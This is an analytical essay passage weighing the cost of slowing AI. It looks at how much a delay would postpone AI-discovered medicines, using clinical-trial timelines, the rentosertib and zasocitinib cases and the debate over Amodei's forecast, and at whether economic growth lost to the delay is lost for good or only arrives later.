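| Actual deaths today, minus deaths at a 20-year-old's mortality | 56 million | Everyone alive gets rejuvenation treatment |
| A constant hazard that falls from 1/40 to 1/1,400 | About 200 million | People of all ages are equally likely to die |

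Bostrom's argument is about life expectancy, and he does not present any of these figures as a forecast. Unlike most people who quote the daily figure, he reduces the expected benefit by the chance that superintelligence kills everyone.

That correction is easy to add to the formula. Let *q* be the probability that AI goes well if nobody slows it down. A patient who dies during a delay has lost a treatment only if the faster path would have delivered one. If it would have ended in catastrophe, she would have died on that path too. The expected toll is therefore

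*q* × *D* × *e* × *s* × *T*.

With *q* at 0.8, the middle case falls from 15.5 million lives to 12.4 million, and with *q* at 0.5, it falls to under 8 million. The more dangerous the fast path is, the fewer people die because of a delay, so people who accept the same medical forecasts but disagree about the danger will disagree about the harm of waiting as well as the benefit.

If superintelligence would kill everyone at launch, launching a year later would also give 8.3 billion people another year of life. If the chance of this is 20 percent, the expected gain is about 1.7 billion years of life, even on the pessimistic assumption that nobody reduces the risk during the delay.

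In the middle case, where AI cures heart disease and cancer and each person who died had lost 16 years, the expected loss is only about 200 million years. Waiting gains roughly eight times that, so on these numbers a delay is clearly good for people alive today, even without any improvement in safety. If AI would instead stop ageing, and each person who died had lost 1,400 years, the expected loss would be about 17 billion years, ten times the gain, and a delay that didn't improve safety would clearly be bad for them.

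## From AI capability to treatments that reach patients

A one-year delay to AI makes patients wait a full year longer only if a lack of AI capability is what holds up their treatment. Often the obstacle is something else, such as a shortage of trial volunteers or a health service that cannot afford the drug. Rentosertib, a pill for pulmonary fibrosis, is a good example to follow through this process because AI did an unusual amount of the early work on it and doctors have now begun the last phase of trials.

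### One drug from target to trial

Most drugs act on a *target*, usually a protein involved in the disease. Software at Insilico Medicine, the company that makes rentosertib, searched data from patients' tissue and picked out a protein called TNIK. The software then generated and refined molecules that might block TNIK. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that this took about 18 months, compared with the usual four or five years. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, a lead investigator says that nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

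Animal tests come next. They take months or longer and often fail to predict what happens in people. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that animal tests reveal only 19 percent of serious human side effects. Some of these researchers belong to groups that campaign against animal experiments, but their review of six decades of trials supports the criticism that animal tests are a poor guide. Between 80 and 91 percent of the drugs that entered human trials failed, and 77 percent of the failures had biological causes, such as the drug being unsafe or not working.

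Human trials have three phases. Phase I mainly tests for a safe dose, Phase II checks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests whether it helps. Rentosertib entered Phase I in 2021. In a small Phase II trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on the placebo.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had dosed the first patient in its Phase III trial. About 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres will take the drug or a placebo for a year, and the trial registry lists the main results as expected in October 2029. If all goes well, approval should come in late 2029 or 2030.

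AI therefore saved about three years at the start, but the human trials will have taken about nine years, only slightly less than the industry's 2025 median of ten (IQVIA, *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval*, 2026).

In summer 2026, Anthropic unveiled a model that it said could help researchers design drugs ten times faster. If design takes 4.5 years and testing takes 10, designing ten times faster cuts the total from 14.5 years to about 10.5. In general, if a fraction *f* of a process becomes *k* times faster, the whole process becomes

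1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

times faster. Here *f* is 0.31 and *k* is 10, so the answer is 1.4. Designing drugs instantly would raise it only to 1.45. A law professor and a drug developer make the same point without the algebra in Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026), where they argue that testing and approval will set the pace once AI can find promising molecules quickly.

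### Where the time goes and where drugs fail

The table combines typical trial durations from *Step 3*, a US Food and Drug Administration guide, with success rates for 2014 to 2023 from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

| Stage | Typical time | Share that go on | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target and molecule | 4–5 years | Unclear | Most of the search | Laboratory checks |
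| Animal tests | Months or longer | Unclear | Choosing tests, replacing some | Animals' own biology |
| Phase I | Several months | 47% | Designing better-behaved molecules | Watching for side effects |
| Phase II | Up to 2 years | 28% | Choosing doses and patients | Finding out if the target matters |
| Phase III | 1–4 years | 55% | Finding sites and volunteers | Waiting for outcomes |
| Regulatory review | 6–12 months | 92% | Drafting and checking documents | Officials' judgement |

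Multiplying the four success rates gives 6.7 percent, so about one in fifteen drugs that enter Phase I reaches the market. The FDA's rates for the individual phases are quite different, but their product is nearly the same.

The three phases together take two to seven years, well short of the ten-year median. Much of the difference comes from slow enrolment and gaps between trials, which grew by three months in 2025, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). AI might help with both by matching patients to trials and drafting paperwork.

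Better-organised trials can also speed up drug development, without any new AI model. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* uses data from a trial of treatments for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, that combined Phases II and III. It assumes the combined trial takes 37 months, compared with a typical 6.7 years for the two phases in sequence. That saves more than three and a half years, slightly more than AI saved on the discovery of rentosertib. Few diseases progress as fast as ALS, so most trials would gain less.

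### How AI-designed drugs have done so far

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In two large trials, about 70 percent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent of those on placebo. The FDA's decision is due in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

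If zasocitinib is approved, headlines will probably overstate what the approval shows about AI. Nimbus, which discovered the drug, used machine learning alongside physics simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a target biologists already knew. The company's head of research rejects the "first AI-approved drug" label, as AIAIAI.FYI notes. Rentosertib is a better test because AI chose both the target and the molecule.

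Other drugs have failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that an ALS drug Verge Genomics identified with its AI never got past an early trial. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion Pharmaceuticals found limited benefit from its drug REC-994.

One drug's result is weak evidence about AI drug discovery, because most drugs fail anyway. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* describes a count by Jayatunga and colleagues in which 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs succeeded in Phase I but only 4 of 10 in Phase II. The Phase II rate is about the historical average, though with only ten drugs the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

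A newer comparison found the same pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that AI-enabled drugs at small companies had a 75 percent success rate in Phase I, well above that of similar companies' other drugs, but did no better than those drugs in Phase II.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a convincing explanation. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, including whether people tolerate it and how the body absorbs it. Phase II tests whether blocking the drug's target helps people with the disease. AI has become good at making molecules, but it has not yet been shown to be better at choosing targets. Existing programs that predict trial results also do worse on Phase II. One of them, HINT, scored 0.847 out of 1 on Phase III trials but only 0.620 on Phase II, according to *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial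 design, conduct, and analysis*.

Better molecules alone save less than the Phase I results suggest. At Norstella's rates, one approval requires about fifteen drugs in Phase I, seven in Phase II and two in Phase III. If Phase I success alone rose from 47 to 75 percent, one approval would require only nine drugs in Phase I, but the numbers in Phases II and III would stay the same. Companies would therefore save only on the shortest and smallest trials. Doubling the Phase II success rate would halve the number of drugs needed in Phase II, so AI that improved our understanding of disease would be worth much more than AI that only designed better molecules.

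### Amodei's forecast

The best-known case that AI will do this is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, a former biologist. Amodei imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks how much extra intelligence would help with each problem, much as economists ask how much another worker would help. Extra intelligence may not help if something else is lacking, just as hiring more pilots doesn't help an air force that has run out of planes.

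Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can do:

- Cells, animals and people change at their own speed, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Some questions need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out some shortcuts.
- Physical laws are absolute.

He expects AI to find ways around many of these over time. It might develop a cell test that replaces an animal experiment, or help improve the trial system.

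Amodei's forecast rests on the claim that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks a shortage of talent limits the number of these discoveries, because the same few researchers make them repeatedly, often on small budgets and years after they became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

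Amodei concludes that powerful AI could make biological discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one, because experiments take time and some must be done in sequence. The likely results he lists include the end of most cancer and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. In September 2026, he still wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

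That forecast fails if every drug needs ten years of trials. Amodei expects most of that time to disappear when drugs work much better. He argues that trials are slow largely because today's drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to tell a small benefit from chance. The Covid-19 vaccines worked very well and won approval in nine months. He thinks about a year from start to finish is realistic for drugs that effective, which would leave time for a few attempts within the decade.

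The statistics support much of this. In a standard trial that compares average results in two groups, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 16/*d*²,

where *d* is the drug's benefit divided by the normal spread (the standard deviation) between patients. A weak drug with a *d* of 0.2 needs 400 patients in each group. One four times as effective needs only 25.

### What trial specialists say in reply

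Ruxandra Teslo, who works on reforming clinical trials, argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that Amodei conflates a trial's chance of success with how long the trial takes. A better drug raises the chance of success, but doctors still have to recruit patients, ship vials and wait for the results.

Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. Researchers have an animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, which predicts drug responses so well that 83.7 percent of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, against 57.8 percent across all diseases. Good predictions haven't been enough to make companies rush to develop these drugs, and only two are in late-stage trials. Proving that a drug prevents fractures takes 10,000 to 16,000 people and three to five years, and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

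The osteoporosis example shows that trials can be expensive even when they are likely to succeed, but it doesn't quite refute Amodei, whose argument is about drugs that work far better than today's. Suppose that 2 percent of untreated patients break a bone each year, and a new drug prevents every fracture from the first dose. In a one-year trial with 500 people on the drug and 500 on a placebo, researchers would expect no fractures in the drug group and ten in the placebo group. If the drug had no effect, ten fractures would be split that unevenly in only about one in 500 trials. A one-year trial of a thousand people could therefore be enough to show that the drug works, whereas a less effective drug would need a far bigger trial.

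Safety is the harder problem. If none of the 500 people on the drug has a fatal side effect, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/500, or 0.6 percent. A patient with a year to live might accept that risk, but regulators could not accept it for a pill that millions of fairly healthy people would take for decades. Very effective drugs should therefore shorten trials most for diseases that kill quickly.

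They should help least with ageing, because proving that a treatment extends life means waiting to see how long people live. Ageing is also where the largest estimates of lost years come from.

The way around this is a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that reliably predicts the outcome doctors care about, such as bone density in place of fractures. Amodei and Teslo both want more of them. Amodei thinks reliable biological markers of ageing may be what longevity research needs most. Teslo warns that qualifying bone density as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials took 12 years, mainly because companies held the data separately, nobody had much incentive to pay for the work, and the regulatory process was slow and opaque, not because the science was lacking.

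She also describes a loop that is hard to speed up. AI needs a lot of human data before it can predict what will work in people, and those data come from trials. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* quotes several biotechnology founders who say much the same. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, points out that measuring primate lifespans can't practically be scaled up. In *AI After Drug Development*, Mahajan, whose company uses AI to develop cancer drugs, also looks for AI's main uses beyond finding more drug candidates.

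History also supports the sceptics. Computers and laboratory tools have improved enormously, while drugs have become harder and more expensive to develop. People in the field call this Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards), as Works in Progress' *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines* explains. But none of those tools could design and direct research by itself, so the past may be a poor guide to what Amodei describes.

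His forecast seems plausible for diseases where a good drug shows its effect within weeks, like psoriasis and many infections. For slow diseases, it depends on regulators accepting surrogate endpoints in far less than 12 years. Powerful AI could help with that, but it could not make the decision.

### Changing the rules

Some reforms would shorten trials whatever happens to AI. In Australia, an ethics committee can approve most early trials, and the company then only has to notify the regulator. People in the industry told Teslo that sites there start dosing patients about twice as fast as in the United States, where companies also need the FDA's clearance. The FDA has 30 days to review an application, but preparing it takes longer.

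The Petrie-Flom Center essay suggests that regulators should ask what uncertainty each trial would resolve. For a *biosimilar*, a near copy of an existing biological drug, laboratory analysis can sometimes resolve nearly all the uncertainty, and the FDA increasingly accepts that another trial of effectiveness may be unnecessary. But only a trial in patients can show whether the idea behind a new kind of Alzheimer's drug is right.

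Regulators have started to adapt. The FDA has issued draft guidance on how companies may use AI in their submissions, and Japan's regulator has created the post of chief AI technology officer, according to Roland. US law now also allows alternatives to some animal tests, as Filipova and colleagues note. These changes had not made development faster overall by 2025. Its typical duration that year matched the longest in a decade.

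### After approval

Someone then has to manufacture the drug, pay for it and prescribe it. The psoriasis pill Sotyktu, a rival to zasocitinib, went on sale in 2022 with hopes of more than $1 billion in annual sales, but sold only $291 million worldwide in 2025. Doctors already had other treatments, so the low sales were no great loss to patients, but they show how slowly approved drugs can spread even in rich countries.

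National borders cause longer delays. The IQVIA Institute found that companies launched 79 new drugs somewhere in the world in 2025, and that 30 of them were available only in China.

The gap between developing a treatment and getting it to patients is worst for the poorest. Combination drugs made HIV survivable in rich countries from 1996, yet most people with HIV in sub-Saharan Africa went without them for more than a decade. They could not afford the drugs, had too few clinics, and lacked governments or donors willing to pay.

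Amodei is more optimistic about access than this record suggests. He guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI, given a huge effort. One of his reasons is that some inventions need fewer clinics. A single-dose malaria vaccine would be far easier to deliver than repeated treatment, and altering mosquitoes so they cannot carry the disease might not require anyone to see a doctor.

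A delay to AI would postpone inventions like these, so it could hurt poor countries badly.

### How much of a delay reaches patients

The pass-through, *s* in the formula for deaths from delay, can be anything from 0 to 1 for the same drug. Suppose a frontier model arrives in January 2028 and finds a way to halt Parkinson's disease. Design and animal tests take two years, so the drug is ready for trials in January 2030. Trials and approval take seven more years. A two-year slowdown would delay the model's arrival to January 2030, and the drug would be ready for trials in January 2032.

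The effect on patients depends on when a trial can start. Parkinson's specialists can run only so many trials at once, and they may already have promised their time and their volunteers to other drugs:

| Trial places open | Treatment arrives at full speed | Treatment arrives after slowdown | Delay for patients | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2030 | January 2037 | January 2039 | 2 years | 1 |
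| January 2031 | January 2038 | January 2039 | 1 year | 0.5 |
| January 2032 | January 2039 | January 2039 | None | 0 |

In every row of the slowdown column, patients get the drug in January 2039. The rows differ only in how much sooner patients could have had it.

If the company would have had to wait *w* years for a trial place anyway, and the slowdown lasts *T* years, then *s* is 1 − *w*/*T* when *T* is greater than *w*, and zero otherwise. Pass-through therefore depends on the length of the slowdown. With a one-year queue, none of a six-week slowdown reaches patients, but half of a two-year slowdown does, and so does 90 percent of a ten-year slowdown. People overlook this when they multiply a short pause by a daily death toll, or when they call a long ban harmless because trials are slow anyway.

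Nobody has measured *s* for AI and medicine. The evidence allows rough guesses for three situations.

**Capability is the bottleneck.** For a disease like Alzheimer's, researchers don't know which target to attack, so adding trial places would mostly produce more failed trials. If finding the answer depends on a better model, nearly all of a delay in AI becomes a delay in treatment. A reasonable range for *s* is 0.8 to 1, which allows for human researchers finding the answer first.

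**Trial capacity is the bottleneck.** A fixed queue for trials would make *s* zero for short delays, but *s* would be higher if a better model could improve the drugs in the queue, even without shortening it. If the Phase II success rate doubled, the same number of Phase II trials would produce about twice as many new treatments, and a two-year slowdown would delay that improvement by two years.

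AI might also shorten the queue by recruiting patients faster or finding surrogate endpoints, as Amodei expects, and a slowdown would delay that too. Capacity is not fixed, since companies completed 4,903 trials in 2024 and 4,364 in 2025, according to Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials 2025* (2026). For a delay of a year or two, *s* might be 0.2 to 0.6.

**Existing models are underused.** Companies have hardly begun to use today's AI to plan trials, and many patients still lack drugs that are decades old. If a 2026 model could already do the job but nobody uses it, delaying the 2028 model changes almost nothing, so *s* is probably below 0.1 in this case.

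If each situation accounted for a third of the deaths that AI could eventually prevent, the midpoints of these ranges would give an average *s* of about 0.45. This is close to the 0.5 used to estimate 15.5 million deaths for each year of delay, but the agreement is partly luck, because the equal thirds are a guess. The average would be higher if the leading causes of death are mainly unsolved scientific problems, and lower if poor organisation causes most preventable deaths.

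The near-term effects of a slowdown are easier to judge. The median time from first human trial to approval is ten years, so most drugs that will reach patients before the mid-2030s are already in trials. Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* argues that these drugs have little to gain from AI because their developers made the most important decisions long ago. If so, a one-year slowdown beginning now would cause few deaths before the mid-2030s, and most of the deaths it caused would come later. But if trials become as short as Amodei hopes, a slowdown would start to cause deaths much sooner.

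### Medical AI during a slowdown

Governments might try to slow the most capable general models while letting medical AI continue. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that this could preserve valuable research tools. It cannot write code or carry out a cyberattack. In July 2021, DeepMind released predicted shapes for every protein in the human body. Researchers had needed about 50 years to work out half of them by hand, according to Transformer.

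AlphaFold had an ideal problem to solve, though. Biologists had spent decades building a clean public archive of protein shapes, and they had reliable ways to check the answers. Nobody has an archive like that for cancer, which is a group of more than 200 diseases. Specialised programs would run short of data whether or not AI development slowed.

Specialised AI systems would not be able to run a whole research programme. Amodei's forecast is about a virtual biologist that chooses the questions, invents new methods and tells people or robots which experiments to run. He says the most common misunderstanding of it is to picture AI as a tool for analysing data. A program trained on protein shapes would never have discovered that a bacterial defence system could edit human genes. If Amodei is right that a few discoveries of this kind drive most progress, an exemption for specialised AI would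 save many useful drugs but lose most of the acceleration he hopes for.

Under either a pause or pacing, researchers would still have general models as well as specialised programs. Patients would lose only the difference between what doctors and scientists could do with those models and what they could have done with better ones. That difference would probably be small in the first year and would grow if the slowdown continued.

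An exemption for medical AI would be hard to write. A company could train a powerful general model and call it a medical one, so regulators would have to test what a model can do outside medicine. Some specialised models are also dangerous, since a program that designs helpful proteins might design toxins. Without an exemption, decisions made for other reasons can delay medical work. Anthropic temporarily withdrew its drug-design model in summer 2026 because of a dispute with the federal government, and the chemists who had hoped to use it had to wait.

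Researchers could spend a slowdown collecting the data that AI lacks. Jory Bell, who invests in AI-driven biology companies, told Transformer that he now favours companies with a new way to build a dataset that doesn't yet exist. Regulators could use the same time to qualify surrogate endpoints and open more trial places, so that later drugs would reach patients faster, which would make up for part of the delay. But researchers and regulators could do all of this without a slowdown, and a slowdown would give them no extra money or staff.

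## Slower economic growth: lasting loss or later arrival

Many people hope that AI will make the world richer as well as healthier. If they are right, slowing AI would hold back wealth as well as treatments. People describe the effect on wealth in two ways that seem to conflict but can both be true of the same delay. Some say that a year of lost growth is never recovered, because all later growth starts from a lower level. Others say that the same wealth arrives later.

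### One delay, measured two ways

Suppose an economy grows by 2 percent a year without advanced AI and by 10 percent a year with it. AI arrives today on the fast path and a year from now on the slow path, where growth then rises to the same 10 percent.

Set today's output at 1 and let growth compound continuously. After *t* years, output on the fast path is exp(0.10*t*), where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. On the slow path, once AI has arrived, output is exp(0.02) × exp(0.10(*t* − 1)). Dividing the slow path by the fast one gives

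exp(−0.08) = 0.923,

which does not depend on *t*. Output is 7.7 percent lower at every date from the first year on. This is a *level loss*, meaning that output stays lower than on the faster path even though the growth rate is the same again.

Now compare the paths by asking when each reaches a given level. If growth rises from *g* to *G* and the delay lasts *T* years, the slow path gets there *L* years after the fast one, where

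*gT* + *G*(*t* + *L* − *T*) = *Gt*, so *L* = *T*(1 − *g*/*G*).

With these numbers, *L* is 0.8 years. It is less than a full year because the economy still grows by 2 percent during the delay, and that growth would have taken 0.2 years at the faster rate.

On an ordinary graph, the two curves rise and seem to diverge. If output today is $100, the gap between them is $21 after ten years and $154 after thirty. On a logarithmic graph, where each step up the axis multiplies output by the same amount, the curves become straight lines that are parallel after the first year. The vertical distance between the lines represents the 7.7 percent loss, and the horizontal distance represents the 0.8-year wait.

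### What closes the gap and what widens it

The loss stays at 7.7 percent only if both paths keep growing at 10 percent forever. Other assumptions give very different results:

| What happens once AI arrives | Output gap after 5 years | Output gap after 9 years | How late each level arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stays at 10% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 0.8 years |
| Output stops at twice today's level | 7.7% | None | 0.8 years |
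| The delayed economy grows at 12% until it catches up | None | None | 0.8 years at first, then falling to zero |
| The growth rate rises in step with output | 14% | 45% | 0.8 years |
| The delay cuts growth to 9% for good | 11% | 15% | 0.8 years at first, then rising |

If output can at most double from today's level, the fast path reaches that ceiling after 6.9 years and the slow path after 7.7, and the two are identical from then on. The total loss from the delay is about 0.8 years' worth of today's output. If the ceiling were 100 times today's output, the same delay would mean a loss of about 79 years' worth.

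Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, derives the general rule. If the date of humanity's end is fixed, a short delay costs roughly its own length multiplied by the difference between how good a year is at the end and how good a year is now. How long humanity lasts drops out of the calculation, except that a longer future may reach greater heights. So a delay can affect every later year until the ceiling without its total cost growing over millions of years. (If progress itself brings about the end, the delay is a gain, as in the earlier example of a sequence that repeats its first period.)

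An economy could plausibly catch up if only one technology had slowed. In his essay for Forethought, Ord notes that fields that fall behind may hold back those that get ahead. If only AI slowed, engineers would keep improving chips, robots and power stations, so AI would arrive in an economy readier to use it. At 12 percent growth, the delayed economy would close the gap four years after AI arrived. But the opposite could happen if investors lost interest during a pause.

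Growth might also accelerate, if a richer world paid for more AI research and that research made it richer still. In the table's version, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. Output then reaches twice today's level in five years, ten times in nine, and infinity in ten, so some physical limit would have to stop the growth first. A year's delay postpones the explosion by 0.8 years. Just before the explosion, the delay leaves output 45 percent lower than it would have been, but output reaches that higher level less than ten months later.

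A permanently lower growth rate is much worse than a late start. If the delay somehow also cut growth from 10 to 9 percent for good, output would be 24 percent lower after 20 years, and the economy would be three years behind and falling further behind. Ord calls this a slow-down, because it stretches the whole growth curve instead of shifting it later.

The United States has had a similar slowdown. Output per hour of work grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 but by an average of 1.6 percent a year since, according to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF. By 2025, output per hour was about 12 percent lower than it would have been at the old rate, a bigger loss than missing the first year of a 10 percent boom.

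### Speeding progress and changing its course

Slowing AI could shift the curve or stretch it, depending partly on whether someone would build the technology anyway. Ord points out that people invented farming independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers only made it start earlier. He is less sure that the Industrial Revolution was bound to happen. If AI development resumes after a pause, the pause looks more like a late start to farming than a world without farming.

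Beckstead's *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013) makes a related distinction between speeding up development and changing the world's trajectory. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have invented it later, so Edison mainly sped up development. The US Constitution could easily have been different, and it still affects policy more than two centuries later, so its framers changed the trajectory. Preventing an existential catastrophe would be an extreme change of trajectory.

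On this view, a one-year delay to an AI boom is similar to the light bulb example. A pause would be more like the Constitution example if it changed who controlled advanced AI or what values people built into it. Beckstead argues that such changes matter most for the far future.

The speed of development can also change its course. Beckstead illustrates this with rough numbers. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of war between major nuclear powers this century, a 1 percent chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1 percent chance that a major nuclear war kills everyone. Suppose also that completing the century's development in 99 years instead of 100 makes war between those powers 1 percent less likely. Extinction risk then falls by one in 100 million, the product of the four figures. If civilisation could otherwise last ten billion years, this adds 100 years to its expected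 future.

Beckstead admits that someone could make up equally reasonable numbers in which faster development loses 100 years. He claims only that the two effects are unlikely to cancel out. If he is right, anyone who counts future generations should care far more about survival than about the 0.8-year wait, as in Bostrom's argument. Some economists have included the effect on survival directly in growth models.

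### Do economies return to trend?

Economists have a lot of evidence on what happens after growth stops for other reasons. They call it *hysteresis* when a temporary shock leaves output lower long afterwards. Cerra, Fatás and Saxena review decades of research in *Hysteresis and Business Cycles* and find that full recoveries are less common than textbooks used to imply.

The largest falls in output or consumption take decades to make up. *Recovery from economic disasters* (Ćorić and Škrabić Perić, 2024) studied 180 cases in 38 countries over two centuries in which either fell by at least 10 percent. It compared growth in the following 60 years with what an average economy would otherwise have achieved. The loss rose above 26 percent within a few years, was still 20 percent after 20 years, and disappeared only after more than 50 years.

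Richer countries recovered faster. After 20 years, the loss was 13 percent in members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and 28 percent elsewhere. In a separate set of 204 disasters since the Second World War, nearly all in poorer countries, the loss was 23 percent even after 40 years. Leaving out disasters that followed booms made little difference, which suggests that the losses were not mainly due to economies returning to normal after growing unsustainably fast.

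The size and duration of the loss also depend on its cause. Ćorić and Škrabić Perić found that wars did more damage than financial crises, but the damage from financial crises lasted longer. Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, likewise found a partial rebound after civil wars and no significant rebound after financial crises. The lasting loss in their data was about 5 percent for a balance of payments crisis, 10 percent for a banking crisis and 15 percent for both together.

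Ordinary recessions often have lasting effects too. Cerra and colleagues cite a study of rich countries in which lower output or slower growth followed more than two-thirds of recessions. Another study estimated that the 2008 financial crisis caused an average loss of 8.4 percent of potential output in 23 countries, close to the 7.7 percent in the invented AI example. Some of that loss may have had another cause, because productivity growth had begun to slow before the crisis. The United States used to look like an exception because it rebounded strongly after recessions, while researchers found very little rebound in other countries.

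Evidence from recessions suggests that lost growth does not always come back. It is only a loose guide to the effects of slowing AI, because recessions do damage that an AI slowdown need not do. *Estimating Hysteresis Effects* finds that some US recessions permanently reduced employment and investment but left output per worker largely unaffected. The harm came from workers, especially the least productive, staying unemployed for long periods or leaving the workforce. A pause in training new models would not obviously put these workers out of work.

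Cerra and colleagues also note that companies cut research in recessions, and that the innovations they miss may be one reason output stays low afterward. This is a closer parallel to an AI slowdown, which would deliberately cut frontier AI research.

Economies may partly recover from wars because people can rebuild what they already know how to build. A country that paused AI while others continued could catch up similarly, by copying what the others had learned. If every country paused, there would be no one to copy, and catching up would depend on the chips, data and ideas people had gathered during the pause.

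New technologies have often spread slowly without anyone trying to stop them. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) describes factories built around a large central engine that drove the machines by belts. Electric power allowed a better layout, but only for owners willing to redesign the factory. Cities had power stations from the 1880s, but change on that scale did not come until after 1914–17.

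Inventing electric motors a year later would have delayed those factories by a year if owners needed thirty years of practice with motors. But owners would have lost little if they were really waiting for old buildings to wear out or for rules to change. A drug that always needs eight years of trials differs in the same way from one that is stuck in a queue.

### What lost output means for people

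Economic output is a poor measure of how well people live, because an extra $1,000 matters more to a farm labourer than to a banker. Ord says this is a good reason for economists to discount money that arrives later, since the people who get it will probably be richer.

How far this shrinks the loss depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. Losing 7.7 percent of income then lowers a rich person's well-being as much as a poor person's, and does as much harm in thirty years as it does now, however much incomes grow in between.

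Suppose instead that well-being is 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is income as a multiple of today's average. From the same 7.7 percent, someone with ten times the average income loses about a tenth as much well-being as someone on the average, and someone with a hundredth of the average loses a hundred times as much. For a person on today's average income whose income grows with the economy, the loss over all future years comes to about 0.8 years of today's income at its present value to them, even with no ceiling on growth. On this second assumption, "later arrival" is a fair description of the loss for the rich but a very poor one for people with almost nothing.

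No individual has an endless future. A woman with thirty years left to live, whatever happens with AI, would have 20 times her present income by the end if growth were 10 percent. A year's delay replaces the 0.8 years in which she would have been richest with 0.8 more years near her present income. Most of her gain is postponed, but she forfeits the part from those richest years, even though she lives to see the boom.

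People in poverty can forfeit much more. Imagine a district that will build its first clinic when its income doubles, which takes 6.9 years on the fast path and 7.7 on the slow one. If 300 people a year die for lack of a clinic, the 0.8-year delay leads to about 240 more deaths. Some of these deaths would also appear in an estimate of deaths from delayed treatments, so adding the two totals would count them twice.

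Slowing AI would delay the clinic only if the district also shared in the growth. If AI made only rich countries richer, the clinic would open no sooner on the fast path, and the district would lose nothing from the slowdown. HIV drugs spread slowly in Africa, which is a reason not to take the district's share for granted.

### Forecasts of growth and what has happened so far

An increase in growth from 2 to 10 percent is an assumption, and nothing like it has happened yet. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy to estimate how much the data centre boom had raised GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centres was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percent of GDP went on imported equipment, which does not add to US output. The boom therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent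 including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom.

Those figures measure the effect of spending and leave out any gain from workers getting more done. Furman sees signs of such gains but calls them "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also found small effects on productivity so far, and they think the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI spread. They still expect large and lasting effects later.

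Others think the gains have started. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports a Stanford economist's claim that US productivity growth doubled in 2025 as companies began to benefit from earlier investment. This pattern is called a *productivity J-curve*, which the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2026) also describes. Companies first spend money and time reorganising around a new technology, and the gains come later.

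The J-curve is plausible, and factory electrification fits it well. But at the bottom of the curve, it is hard to tell whether a technology will transform the economy. Investment cannot settle the question either. The five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses such spending to work out how large a productivity boom companies expect, but they could be wrong.

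Jason Furman expects growth in US output per hour to rise from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent, far below the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for, according to 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI Really Raised Productivity?"). Furman thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. In the same report, the economist Ilian Mihov sees no AI miracle in the figures.

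The same formulas show how much depends on the forecast:

| Growth in output per hour with AI | Level loss from a one-year delay | How late each level arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Furman's forecast) | 1.0% | 0.4 years |
| 10% (Silicon Valley's hope) | 8.1% | 0.85 years |

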